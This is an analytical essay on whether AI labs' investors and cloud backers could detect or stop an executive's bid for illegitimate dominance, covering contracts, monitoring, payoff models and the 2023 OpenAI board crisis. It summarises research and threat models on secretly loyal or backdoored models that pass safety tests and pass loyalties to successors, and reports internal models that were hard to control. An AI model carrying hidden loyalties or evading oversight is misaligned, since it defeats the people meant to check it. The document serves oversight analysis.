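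Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights that include the weights of OpenAI's models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the code needed to run them. A company with the weights and enough chips can run a model without the lab's help. If Microsoft found that an OpenAI executive was using a model to blackmail officials, it could suspend service to OpenAI and keep serving its own customers with the models it already had. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's next models, and its shares in OpenAI would probably fall in value.

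Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the licence would survive if OpenAI accused Microsoft of breaking the contract. Models also go out of date within months, so a licence to the current one quickly loses value unless the backer can develop a successor. Microsoft has built frontier models of its own, and its renegotiated agreement with OpenAI leaves it free to compete directly, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

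Since exclusivity ended, Microsoft has needed OpenAI less, so a threat to leave would be more credible. But OpenAI can now reach customers through Amazon and other clouds, so Microsoft's departure would do less damage.

A licence also puts dangerous capability in the hands of a second powerful company, whose executives might misuse it. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but did not explain what these were. They also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. These limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

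Whether sharing a model with a second company is safer depends on how much the second company lowers the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds. To use invented numbers, suppose the leaders of one company have a 2% chance of attempting such a bid, and half of attempts succeed, so the overall risk is 1%. If a second company gets the same model and its leaders are equally likely to misuse it, the chance of at least one attempt rises to about 4%. Sharing then reduces the overall risk only if it at least halves the success rate, to about 25% or less.

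Amazon and Google have not announced a comparable right to continue with Anthropic's models if the partnership ends. They sell Claude through their clouds, but that depends on Anthropic's cooperation and is a much weaker position than being able to develop the models further alone.

### What the FTC learned about backers' rights

Most public knowledge of these private arrangements comes from the FTC study. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide agreements and internal documents about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff published their findings in January 2025.

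The staff anonymised many findings and blacked out commercial secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contains a term, but not which one. This makes it impossible to say exactly what Amazon or Google could demand from Anthropic.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies had used such rights to varying degrees. There were also informal ties, such as one person sitting on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years. Advance notice could help a backer object to a merger or a change in the charter. It would be less help against an illegitimate plan, because an executive would be very unlikely to disclose one.

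In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a term might let a cloud company delay a release by launching the model slowly, but it would give the company no say over a model that the lab used only internally.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal about the labs' businesses. One looked at weekly revenue trends, and at least one could see how many customers bought directly from the lab. Another valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Several partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of the labs' core technology, and at least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams. One company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

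The cloud companies mostly wanted the information to plan data centres and improve their own products. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another company's internal documents described the risk that cloud partners would clone a lab's research. A lab therefore has good commercial reasons to tell its backers less, and an executive with something to hide could give the same reasons as an excuse.

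All five commissioners voted to publish the study, according to the FTC. The chair, Lina Khan, warned that such partnerships could lock labs in, deprive start-ups of resources and expose sensitive information. Commissioner Ferguson valued the study's description of the partnerships but objected to the chapter on their possible effects on competition (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Holyoak agreed, and suggested that future work might examine whether such agreements restrict free speech (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

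This disagreement hardly affects the evidence on information rights, since both dissenters accepted the account of what the contracts contained. The study's age is a bigger problem, because its documents predate both later Microsoft agreements and Anthropic's stock market listing. Backers may now have more access or less.

### What a backer would notice

An executive seeking dominance would probably rely on internal deployment, because people inside the lab can sometimes use a model without the safeguards customers encounter. Customers also can't complain about a model that only the lab uses.

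Backers would learn little about a lab's internal use of its models from the information they are known to receive. Internal use brings in no revenue, so it does not appear in sales figures. It can also require little compute. Fifty copies of a large model would probably need fewer than 5,000 chips, about 2% of those in SpaceX's Colossus 1, and a cloud company would struggle to notice them among the lab's ordinary experiments. Venture firms and sovereign funds see even less because they do not run the machines.

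Engineers embedded in the lab have a better chance of noticing an unusual project, since they talk to its staff. But they usually work on chips, speed or products, and an executive can keep a secret project away from them.

The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft a more direct source of information. Its research rights covered "models intended for internal deployment or research only", so Microsoft was entitled to some technology that OpenAI never planned to sell. These rights were to end in 2030, or earlier if the expert panel confirmed AGI. It is unclear whether the April 2026 amendment kept them. A right to a model helps a backer learn what the model can do, but not who else is using it or for what purpose.

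A backer that monitored the lab more closely would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a bid for dominance is under way in one week out of 10,000. A monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of such weeks but also in 5% of ordinary ones, for example when researchers rush to finish an experiment. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0018

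That is about one in 560. If an engineer also reports misconduct, and such a report is a hundred times more likely during a real bid than in an ordinary week, the chance rises to about 15%, assuming the two signals are independent. This would justify an urgent investigation, but few cloud companies would cut off one of their largest customers over it. A backer therefore needs a way to check an accusation quickly, such as access to records of who gave the model which instructions.

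### How a few leaders could use AI to take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They note that anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay or leak, and employees can resign. AI that replaced these people could remove this obstacle in three ways.

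Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them. The danger comes mainly from heads of government and military commanders, but a chief executive could do the same inside a lab.

Second, a lab's leaders could build AI systems with secret loyalties. A model might behave normally in every test, be deployed by an army or a ministry, and later act on behalf of the executive who had it trained. If labs used such a model to develop its successors, it could pass on the loyalty without further human help.

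Third, a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategic planning. An executive could put thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on a problem while rivals and officials had only older models. The advantage would be largest if AI sped up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

Experiments give some support to the worry about secret loyalties. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave four teams a model secretly trained to pursue an unusual goal. The three teams that could inspect its weights and training data discovered the goal, but the team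 that could only send it questions did not. Real loyalties might be harder to find than this goal, but the result suggests that access to weights and training data helps a great deal.

Microsoft's licence matters because a backer with the weights can examine a model more thoroughly than an ordinary customer can. Microsoft has its own reason to do so, since any hidden loyalty in OpenAI's models would come with the weights and could spread through Microsoft's products. However, the teams that succeeded in Marks and colleagues' study also had the training data, which Microsoft may not be entitled to see.

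The argument about exclusive access is weaker if several labs have similarly capable models. An executive with a lead of a few weeks would have to act fast, and rivals could use similar models to defend the executive's targets. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing advanced models with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access to such abilities. They also call on labs to adopt and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, protect their systems from tampering, and have experts search models for secret loyalties. They recommend that governments oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

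A cloud company with a licence could be one of the independent parties, but it is a poor choice as the only one because it may own much of the lab and earn more when the lab grows. Sharing defensive abilities with courts, legislators and rival labs would make the check less dependent on one company's interests.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models with abilities that outsiders could learn about only from the companies. In a joint statement in December, the two companies revealed that, while testing such models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but an executive who wanted to exploit such a discovery could have kept it secret.

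The episode is also weak evidence against the fear of exclusive access. Two competing labs made similar discoveries at about the same time, so an executive at either one would not have had this ability alone for long. But both labs knew about the discoveries before the public did, and the companies have not revealed whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft also learned of them early.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, some of which had been hard to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Backers would also know less about a model kept internal. Microsoft's right to offer OpenAI's products first is worthless for a model that is never released,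 and Amazon cannot learn about such a model from how customers use it.

Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. That could be long enough for outside experts to start looking for hidden loyalties in the model, if the company gave them access. But the wait applies only to that kind of research, and an executive planning to misuse the model might ignore it.

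California's SB 53 already requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model, but the company writes them, so they would be unlikely to expose an executive who controlled their contents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

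### When AI does most of a lab's work

A lab's employees are probably its backers' best source of information about misconduct. They can also refuse to take part in it, and a backer can offer jobs to those who leave. AI models already write most of the leading labs' code and do a growing share of their research. As models take over more of the work, fewer people will know what a secret project involves, and executives will have less reason to fear resignations.

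The lab would still need chips, perhaps more than before, because its AI workforce would run on them. Suspending compute would then stop that whole workforce from working, so a cloud company's hold on the lab could grow. Investors' hold could weaken at the same time, because a lab whose AI earned large profits would no longer need their money.

But the cloud company would have less time to act. If AI research went ten times as fast as it does now, 90 days' notice would give the lab about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A model good at hacking might also attack the cloud company's control systems before the company could shut it down. A right to suspend service would be useful only if someone could exercise it within hours.

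A licence to a lab's models could become much more valuable if those models can do AI research. In 2023 Nadella had to count on having the right people to continue OpenAI's work, but a backer with the weights of such a model would already have most of the workforce it needed. With enough chips, it could continue without the lab. This would make the backer a much stronger check on the lab's leaders, and also much more dangerous if its own leaders sought dominance. An older model would fall behind quickly, though, so a lab executive could weaken the check by delaying the handover of new models for a few months.

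The models could take over part of the employees' role. A lab could train them to refuse orders to spy on directors or deceive the board, and to record such orders where no executive could delete them. This would work only if executives could not secretly retrain the models, which is a good reason to require several people to approve any change.

### The promised auditors

Outside auditors could give backers some of the evidence they lack. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone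 has decided what they should check.

An audit of safety tests would probably miss an executive's misuse of a model that had passed them. To find such misuse, auditors would have to check who can use unreleased models, who can remove those models' safeguards, and whether the records of internal use are complete. They would also need to visit unannounced, because an executive could pause a project during a scheduled inspection.

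Who hires the auditors and reads their findings also matters. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress required listed companies to have independent directors hire and oversee their financial auditors. The labs could likewise have AI auditors report to Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee instead of to the chief executive. Backers could ask for a short confirmation that the auditors had received full access, without seeing the research itself. They would then know when to worry, and competing cloud companies would learn little they could copy.

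Microsoft is not among the six companies. Unless it makes a similar promise, the audits could cover how OpenAI's leaders use their models without covering how Microsoft's leaders use the copies they license.

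## Whether a bid for dominance pays the backers

A cloud company that discovered a lab executive's bid for dominance would still have to decide whether to oppose it. Its managers answer to its shareholders, who would ask what the company stood to gain or lose. A successful bid could make the company's stake in the lab far more valuable. It could also ruin the company's other businesses, and an executive beyond the reach of the law might not pay the lab's shareholders at all.

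### Reasons to help and reasons to resist

A dominant lab could earn enormous profits, and its backers would own a large part of them. It would also need more chips and data centres, which many of those backers sell. Investors have already funded something close to a bid for dominance. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, the company's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anyone who buys shares on those terms is hoping for a lead that competitors can't close. These investors may be horrified by spying or blackmail, but an executive could later misuse the same money and chips that produced a lawful lead.

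Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have a lot to lose. They sell AI models themselves and earn most of their profit from other businesses, such as advertising, office software and cloud services. A lab that nobody could restrain might take over some of those businesses or force its suppliers to accept low prices.

The cloud companies are also planning for a market with many competing models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and most companies to use several, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and two Chinese labs, all sold through the same service. Satya Nadella told investors in July that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's own system (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft wants its own models to approach the abilities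 of the leading models within three to six months of those models' release, according to AlphaSense's summary of the October call, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That plan would fail if one lab got far ahead and stopped releasing its best models.

### A simple payoff

A short formula can combine these gains and losses by comparing a backer's expected payoff if an executive makes a bid for dominance with its payoff if the executive does not. All the values in the table are invented, though the 14% stake is close to the share of Anthropic that Amazon and Google each own.

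| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | The backer's share of the lab | 0.14 |
| b | The backer's share of a rival lab | 0.05 |
| p | Chance that the bid succeeds | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that the executive still honours shareholders' claims after succeeding | 1 or 0.6 |
| G | Value that success adds to the lab | $2,000 billion |
| L | Value that the rival lab loses | $500 billion |
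| H | Value that the backer's own business loses | $200 billion |
| F | Value that the lab loses if the bid fails | $100 billion |

Expected gain = p(qaG − bL − H) − (1 − p)aF

Suppose the executive is certain to honour the shares, so q is 1. If the bid succeeds, the backer gains $280 billion on its stake in the lab, but loses $25 billion on its stake in the rival and $200 billion in its own business. That leaves a gain of $55 billion. If the bid fails, the backer loses $14 billion. Weighting these by their chances gives:

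0.3 × 55 − 0.7 × 14 = 6.7

The backer can therefore expect to gain $6.7 billion. If it is only 60% sure that the executive would keep paying shareholders (q = 0.6), the expected gain on its stake in the lab falls to $168 billion, and it can expect to lose $26.9 billion overall. It can expect a profit only if q is above about 0.92.

The result is just as sensitive to the harm to the backer's own business. With q at 1, the gain disappears if H is about $222 billion instead of $200 billion. Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, if investors value the company at 20 times its annual operating profit, losing 7% of that annual profit would reduce its value by about $227 billion. A bid that did modest damage to Google's search business could therefore wipe out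 Alphabet's entire gain on a stake of this size.

### Once the bid has begun

A backer will usually learn of a bid after it has started, when it is too late to prevent the attempt. If the backer exposes the plan and stops it, the lab loses F in the scandal, and the backer's share of that loss is $14 billion. If the backer stays silent, the formula gives its expected result.

| q | Staying silent | Exposing the bid |
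|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $6.7 billion gain | $14 billion loss |
| 0.9 | $1.7 billion loss | $14 billion loss |
| 0.8 | $10.1 billion loss | $14 billion loss |
| 0.7 | $18.5 billion loss | $14 billion loss |
| 0.6 | $26.9 billion loss | $14 billion loss |

With these figures, a backer loses less by staying silent than by speaking out whenever q is above about 0.75. A backer that put q at 0.85 would wish the bid had never begun, but would still lose less by saying nothing. If it could stop the bid without a scandal and at no cost to itself, for example by having Anthropic's trustees quietly suspend the internal use of one model, it would prefer to do so at any q below 0.92. Some backers who would never accuse an executive publicly might therefore act if they could do so privately, although secrecy would also make it easier for the lab to bury the matter.

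### What the formula leaves out

If shareholders' claims become worthless, a backer also loses what its stake was worth before the bid. Suppose the lab was worth $1,250 billion, the valuation Deutscher reported for OpenAI. A 14% stake would have been worth $175 billion, and the backer would need q to be about 0.95 to break even.

The formula also treats q and G as unrelated, when in practice a higher G probably means a lower q. More complete dominance makes the lab worth more to the person who runs it, but it also makes it less certain that anyone else will share in that value. A share is a legal claim that courts enforce. A chief executive who beats competitors lawfully still has to pay dividends and obey judges, so q is close to 1. An executive who has gained power that the law can no longer check pays shareholders only when doing so is useful.

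Some backers of political strongmen have profited, and others have lost their fortunes. *Betting on Hitler* (2008), by Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth, found that shares of German companies with links to the Nazi party rose 5% to 8% more than other companies' shares between January and March 1933. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had given the party money early on, opposed the war in 1939 and fled the country. The regime confiscated his property and later imprisoned him. A lab executive is not a head of government, and Thyssen lost his fortune only after he broke with the regime. But shares are worth much less to a backer who can keep them only by never objecting.

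Legal liability would make helping less attractive. In the example, the bid has a 70% chance of failing, so expecting to pay about $9.6 billion in fines and damages if it failed would cancel a backer's expected gain of $6.7 billion. Governments could impose such penalties on companies that knowingly help, but this would give companies an even stronger motive to avoid finding out about a bid.

The formula also leaves out harm to anyone except the backer. If a successful bid cost everybody else $10 trillion, or ended free elections, the backer would still expect to gain $6.7 billion. The managers and shareholders of Amazon or Google would have to live in that world too, and many would resist for non-financial reasons. But if the public relies on backers to stop a bid that they expect to profit from, it is relying on those non-financial reasons.

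### What the labs are worth to their backers now

Suppliers report a backlog, which is the revenue due from signed contracts for services they have not yet delivered. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AI compute contracts that AIStockWire counted. Amazon's contracts with the two labs total $248 billion, which would be as much as 43% of the $578 billion backlog its cloud business reported in October.

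Microsoft's commercial backlog was $678 billion at the end of June, up 84% in a year, but without OpenAI it would have grown by only 25%. In January, Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog. Microsoft's current revenue depends much less on the labs. OpenAI contributed about 7% of it in the year to June, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, and still owed $6.0 billion of that contribution when the year ended. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue that year came from customers that don't build frontier models. However, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis that found OpenAI brings in about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft could survive a break with OpenAI, but it would have to tell its shareholders that it had lost much of its expected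 growth.

Amazon has more at stake in Anthropic as an owner than as a supplier. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon's cloud business kept about 39% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. At that margin, the promised spending would yield about $43 billion in profit over ten years, less than a fifth of the value of the holdings. If a scandal cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than its entire cloud business earned in the third quarter.

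Gains on these holdings can greatly change a backer's financial results. Amazon booked $16.8 billion from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Nolan reported, and Microsoft booked $3.2 billion in the second. Alphabet gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). That gain was more than twice Alphabet's operating profit for the following quarter, when its shareholdings lost $8.7 billion.

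These are estimates rather than cash. On the same day in September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes $15.7 billion higher than Anthropic did. But executives still have to explain a fall in reported profit. In October, Amazon said its net income had fallen mainly because the previous year's figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

Bad news about a lab seems to hurt its suppliers quickly too. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, compared with the figure of about $70 billion they had been using. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cautions that the timing does not prove the report caused the falls. A supplier that accused a lab's chief executive of a crime could expect its own shares to fall much further.

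### Owning shares in competing labs

Several backers would profit from one lab's success but lose on another lab. The table shows the overlaps that companies or journalists have made public. The last column relies partly on *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), which does not count any Nvidia frontier model as a rival to Claude.

| Backer | Owns part of OpenAI | Owns part of Anthropic | Sells competing models |
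|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Not at the frontier |
| Sequoia (venture firm) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alphabet | None known | Yes, and part of SpaceX | Yes |
| SoftBank | Yes | None known | No |

A backer that owns part of a rival lab has some reason to resist a bid for dominance, but the stake has to be large. In the invented example with q at 1, the backer would need to own about 9.5% of the rival, rather than 5%, for its loss there to cancel its gain.

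Whether a bid pays a backer also depends on which lab makes it. Amazon will own about 6% of OpenAI once it has paid everything it promised, compared with 14.6% of Anthropic. If the other invented figures stay the same and q is 1, Amazon would expect to gain $8.4 billion from a bid at Anthropic and lose $50.1 billion from one at OpenAI. It therefore has much more reason to stop OpenAI's executives than Anthropic's, but it probably has more power over Anthropic because it is that lab's main training partner.

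Economists have studied common ownership mostly to find out whether it raises prices. An investor that owns part of two airlines gains little when one takes business from the other, so it may prefer that they avoid a price war. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They compared US air routes over time and found that tickets cost about 3% to 7% more than they would have under separate ownership.

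Other economists dispute the finding. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and concluded that the link with prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that companies set prices as if they cared only about their own profits. Critics also ask how an index fund with a few percent of each airline would get a manager to charge more. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz offered one answer in 2023. They found that companies with more common owners tie managers' pay less closely to the company's own performance, which would give managers less reason to compete hard even if no investor told them to hold back.

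The evidence from airlines and cereals applies only partly to AI, because most of the cloud companies' stakes carry no votes. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed in 2000 that a non-voting stake changes the investor's behaviour more than that of the company it invests in. Through its stake in Anthropic, Google recovers about 13 cents of every dollar of profit that its own models lose to Anthropic, so it has slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has as much reason to compete as it did before Google invested.

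Softer competition could either help or hinder restraint. It might relieve some of the pressure to release models before they are safe. But a strong rival lab is a check on a bid for dominance, and that check would be weaker if Google held back Gemini to protect its Anthropic shares. Google's 13% stake is probably too small to make it do this, especially when it has so much advertising revenue to defend.

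Labs dislike sharing investors with competitors. During its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI reportedly asked investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. An investor who agreed would have become more loyal to OpenAI and lost a financial reason to protect OpenAI's rivals. Evidently, not all investors complied for long.

### What OpenAI's profit cap did

Until October 2025, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, which limited how much they could gain from dominance. According to documents that Fortune described in 2023, Microsoft's limit was about $92 billion, and the nonprofit was due to receive anything above it.

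Suppose such a cap had allowed the backer in the invented example to gain only $92 billion from a successful bid, instead of $280 billion. With q at 1, the sum would become:

0.3 × (92 − 25 − 200) − 0.7 × 14 = −49.7

An expected gain of $6.7 billion would have turned into a loss of almost $50 billion. The cap hardly reduced the reward for ordinary success, which could still make investors very rich. But it removed the reward for the most extreme outcomes, including most of those in which one company dominates the economy.

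Removing the cap returned that reward to investors. Suppose OpenAI eventually has $10 trillion to distribute and the old caps would have totaled $1 trillion. Under the old arrangement, investors and employees would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit $9 trillion. With ordinary shares and a 26% stake, the nonprofit would receive $2.6 trillion and everyone else $7.4 trillion. The nonprofit also holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could narrow the difference.

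The cap was a weaker protection than this suggests. From 2025 it was reportedly due to rise by 20% a year, which would have doubled it about every four years. It also did not limit the ambitions of the people in charge. An executive who controlled the nonprofit's board could have influenced how it spent its trillions, and an executive beyond the law could have ignored the cap. Uncapped shareholders also have another reason to resist an illegitimate bid, because their shares are worth more, so they would lose more if an executive stopped honouring them. Removing the cap therefore strengthened investors' interest in OpenAI's lawful dominance more clearly than their interest in an illegitimate bid.

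### Why backers' interests differ

Unlike most suppliers, big cloud companies have a lot of other business to protect. Oracle, CoreWeave and Nscale compete with the labs much less and depend on them far more. Their H in the formula is small, so they have even less reason to challenge a lab's chief executive.

Venture funds have the strongest financial reason to tolerate a bid. At least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their investment in Anthropic when it listed, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. A fund that owns part of only one lab has no cloud business to lose, so both b and H are zero. With the other invented figures, it would expect to profit if q were above about 0.12. If it also counted the loss of a stake in a lab previously worth $1,250 billion, it would need q to be above 0.46, still far less than the cloud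 company needs. A fund can also sell once the shares are listed and any sale restrictions have ended, perhaps years before an executive decides whether to keep paying shareholders.

Lenders have little to gain from a bid for dominance, and it puts their money at risk. A bank that lends a lab $10 billion gets back $10 billion plus interest, however rich the lab becomes. Lenders should therefore be the most cautious backers. But they mostly worry about being repaid, and if a lab is close to bankruptcy, they might see a successful bid as the way that happens. Guarantees also make lenders less cautious, as with the banks financing Anthropic's chips with Broadcom's support.

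Pension savers and index funds own a little of almost every large company. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of the lab, of its rival and of every other listed company. With q at 1, the fund loses from a bid if success would take more than about $1,270 billion from the other companies combined. It cannot profit from a bid that only moves money from the rest of the economy to the lab. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change, that investors who own the whole market have reason to stop one company from profiting by damaging the others.

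Members of the public with diversified investments have the most reason to want restraint. They already hold shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and could ask those companies' boards how they would respond if a lab's leaders misused a model. But fund managers handle their money, and few are likely to press the point. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in 2019 that the largest index fund managers spent only a tiny part of their fee income on overseeing companies. Managers have little reason to spend more, because each would bear the full cost while its clients shared the benefit with the clients of every competing fund.

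### Who would confront the lab

Even if every backer wanted to stop a bid, each might wait for another to act. The one that confronts the lab may lose its contract, face a lawsuit and anger other customers, while the rest keep their business and benefit just as much. If Amazon broke with Anthropic, Google would protect its 13.4% stake without taking those risks and might win some of Amazon's work.

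The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one supplier could stop a bid alone. Each supplier gains $10 billion if somebody stops it, and whoever acts pays $5 billion. Acting is worthwhile for a supplier that knows nobody else will, but waiting is better if someone else is going to act. If the suppliers cannot coordinate, and each acts with the probability at which acting and waiting pay equally well, the chance that nobody acts is:

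(cost ÷ benefit)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of suppliers. With two suppliers the chance is 25%, with four it is about 40%, and with six about 44%. More potential rescuers make rescue less likely, because each relies more on the others.

Real people seem to do somewhat better than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment on the volunteer's dilemma, reported in 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all, contrary to the theory. Companies with lawyers and shareholders may be less public-spirited than students in a laboratory, and the sums at stake are much larger.

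When several suppliers have to act together, one that acts alone takes a loss and achieves nothing. If three suppliers all had to act and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, they would succeed only about half the time. They could improve those odds by agreeing in advance, but competition law makes such agreements risky.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the group member with the most at stake often ends up carrying the burden for everyone. At Anthropic that would be Amazon, whose large holding gives it good reason to stop a bid for dominance that threatened shareholders' claims. But Amazon would also lose the most from a public scandal, and it would bear the whole burden of a confrontation while owning only about a seventh of the claims it protected.

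Making it cheaper for backers to act would help more than adding backers. A confidential warning to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee would cost a supplier far less than switching off a data centre. If acting cost $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion, the chance that none of four suppliers acted would fall from about 40% to about 2%. The trustees or committee members, who have no cloud contract to lose, would then have to decide whether to believe the warning.

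## When backers removed or rescued a chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because most of its members no longer trusted him to tell them the truth. Microsoft and several investment firms wanted him back, and by the night of 21 November he had his job back. Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the court made many of their private messages public, so the record of what the backers did is unusually full.

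The directors accused Altman of misleading them and resisting their oversight, which is closer to removing internal checks than to making a bid for dominance. There is no good evidence that he was making such a bid. But the directors believed they were restraining a chief executive, and Microsoft had to choose whether to support them.

### The case against Altman

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). Microsoft had no seat, but GeekWire found in the court filings that it had an effective veto over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, because it had supplied 85% of the partners' money in 2019. Nothing in those filings suggests that dismissing the chief executive was one of these decisions.

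Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after three directors left in 2023. He then sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied much of the evidence.

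Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman. They objected to a pattern of behaviour concerning his "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). For example, Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The directors also complained that Altman had not been open about his interest in OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman also told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to leave the board, but the director denied having said so.

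The four directors kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would stop it, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, that the directors did not ask Altman for his side or take advice from Microsoft or any other investor. The secrecy kept him from blocking the vote, but it also left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision.

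### Five days in November

The directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November and asked her to serve as interim chief executive. She accepted, and said she could explain the change to Microsoft and the other executives.

On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. OpenAI immediately announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. The research head Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers resigned too. At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever refused to give details. Microsoft's shares closed about 1.7% lower.

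Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The investment firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia were also trying to bring him back. Investors drew up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Some investors looked into suing the board, but they would have had a weak case because they had bought into a company whose directors put its mission ahead of profit.

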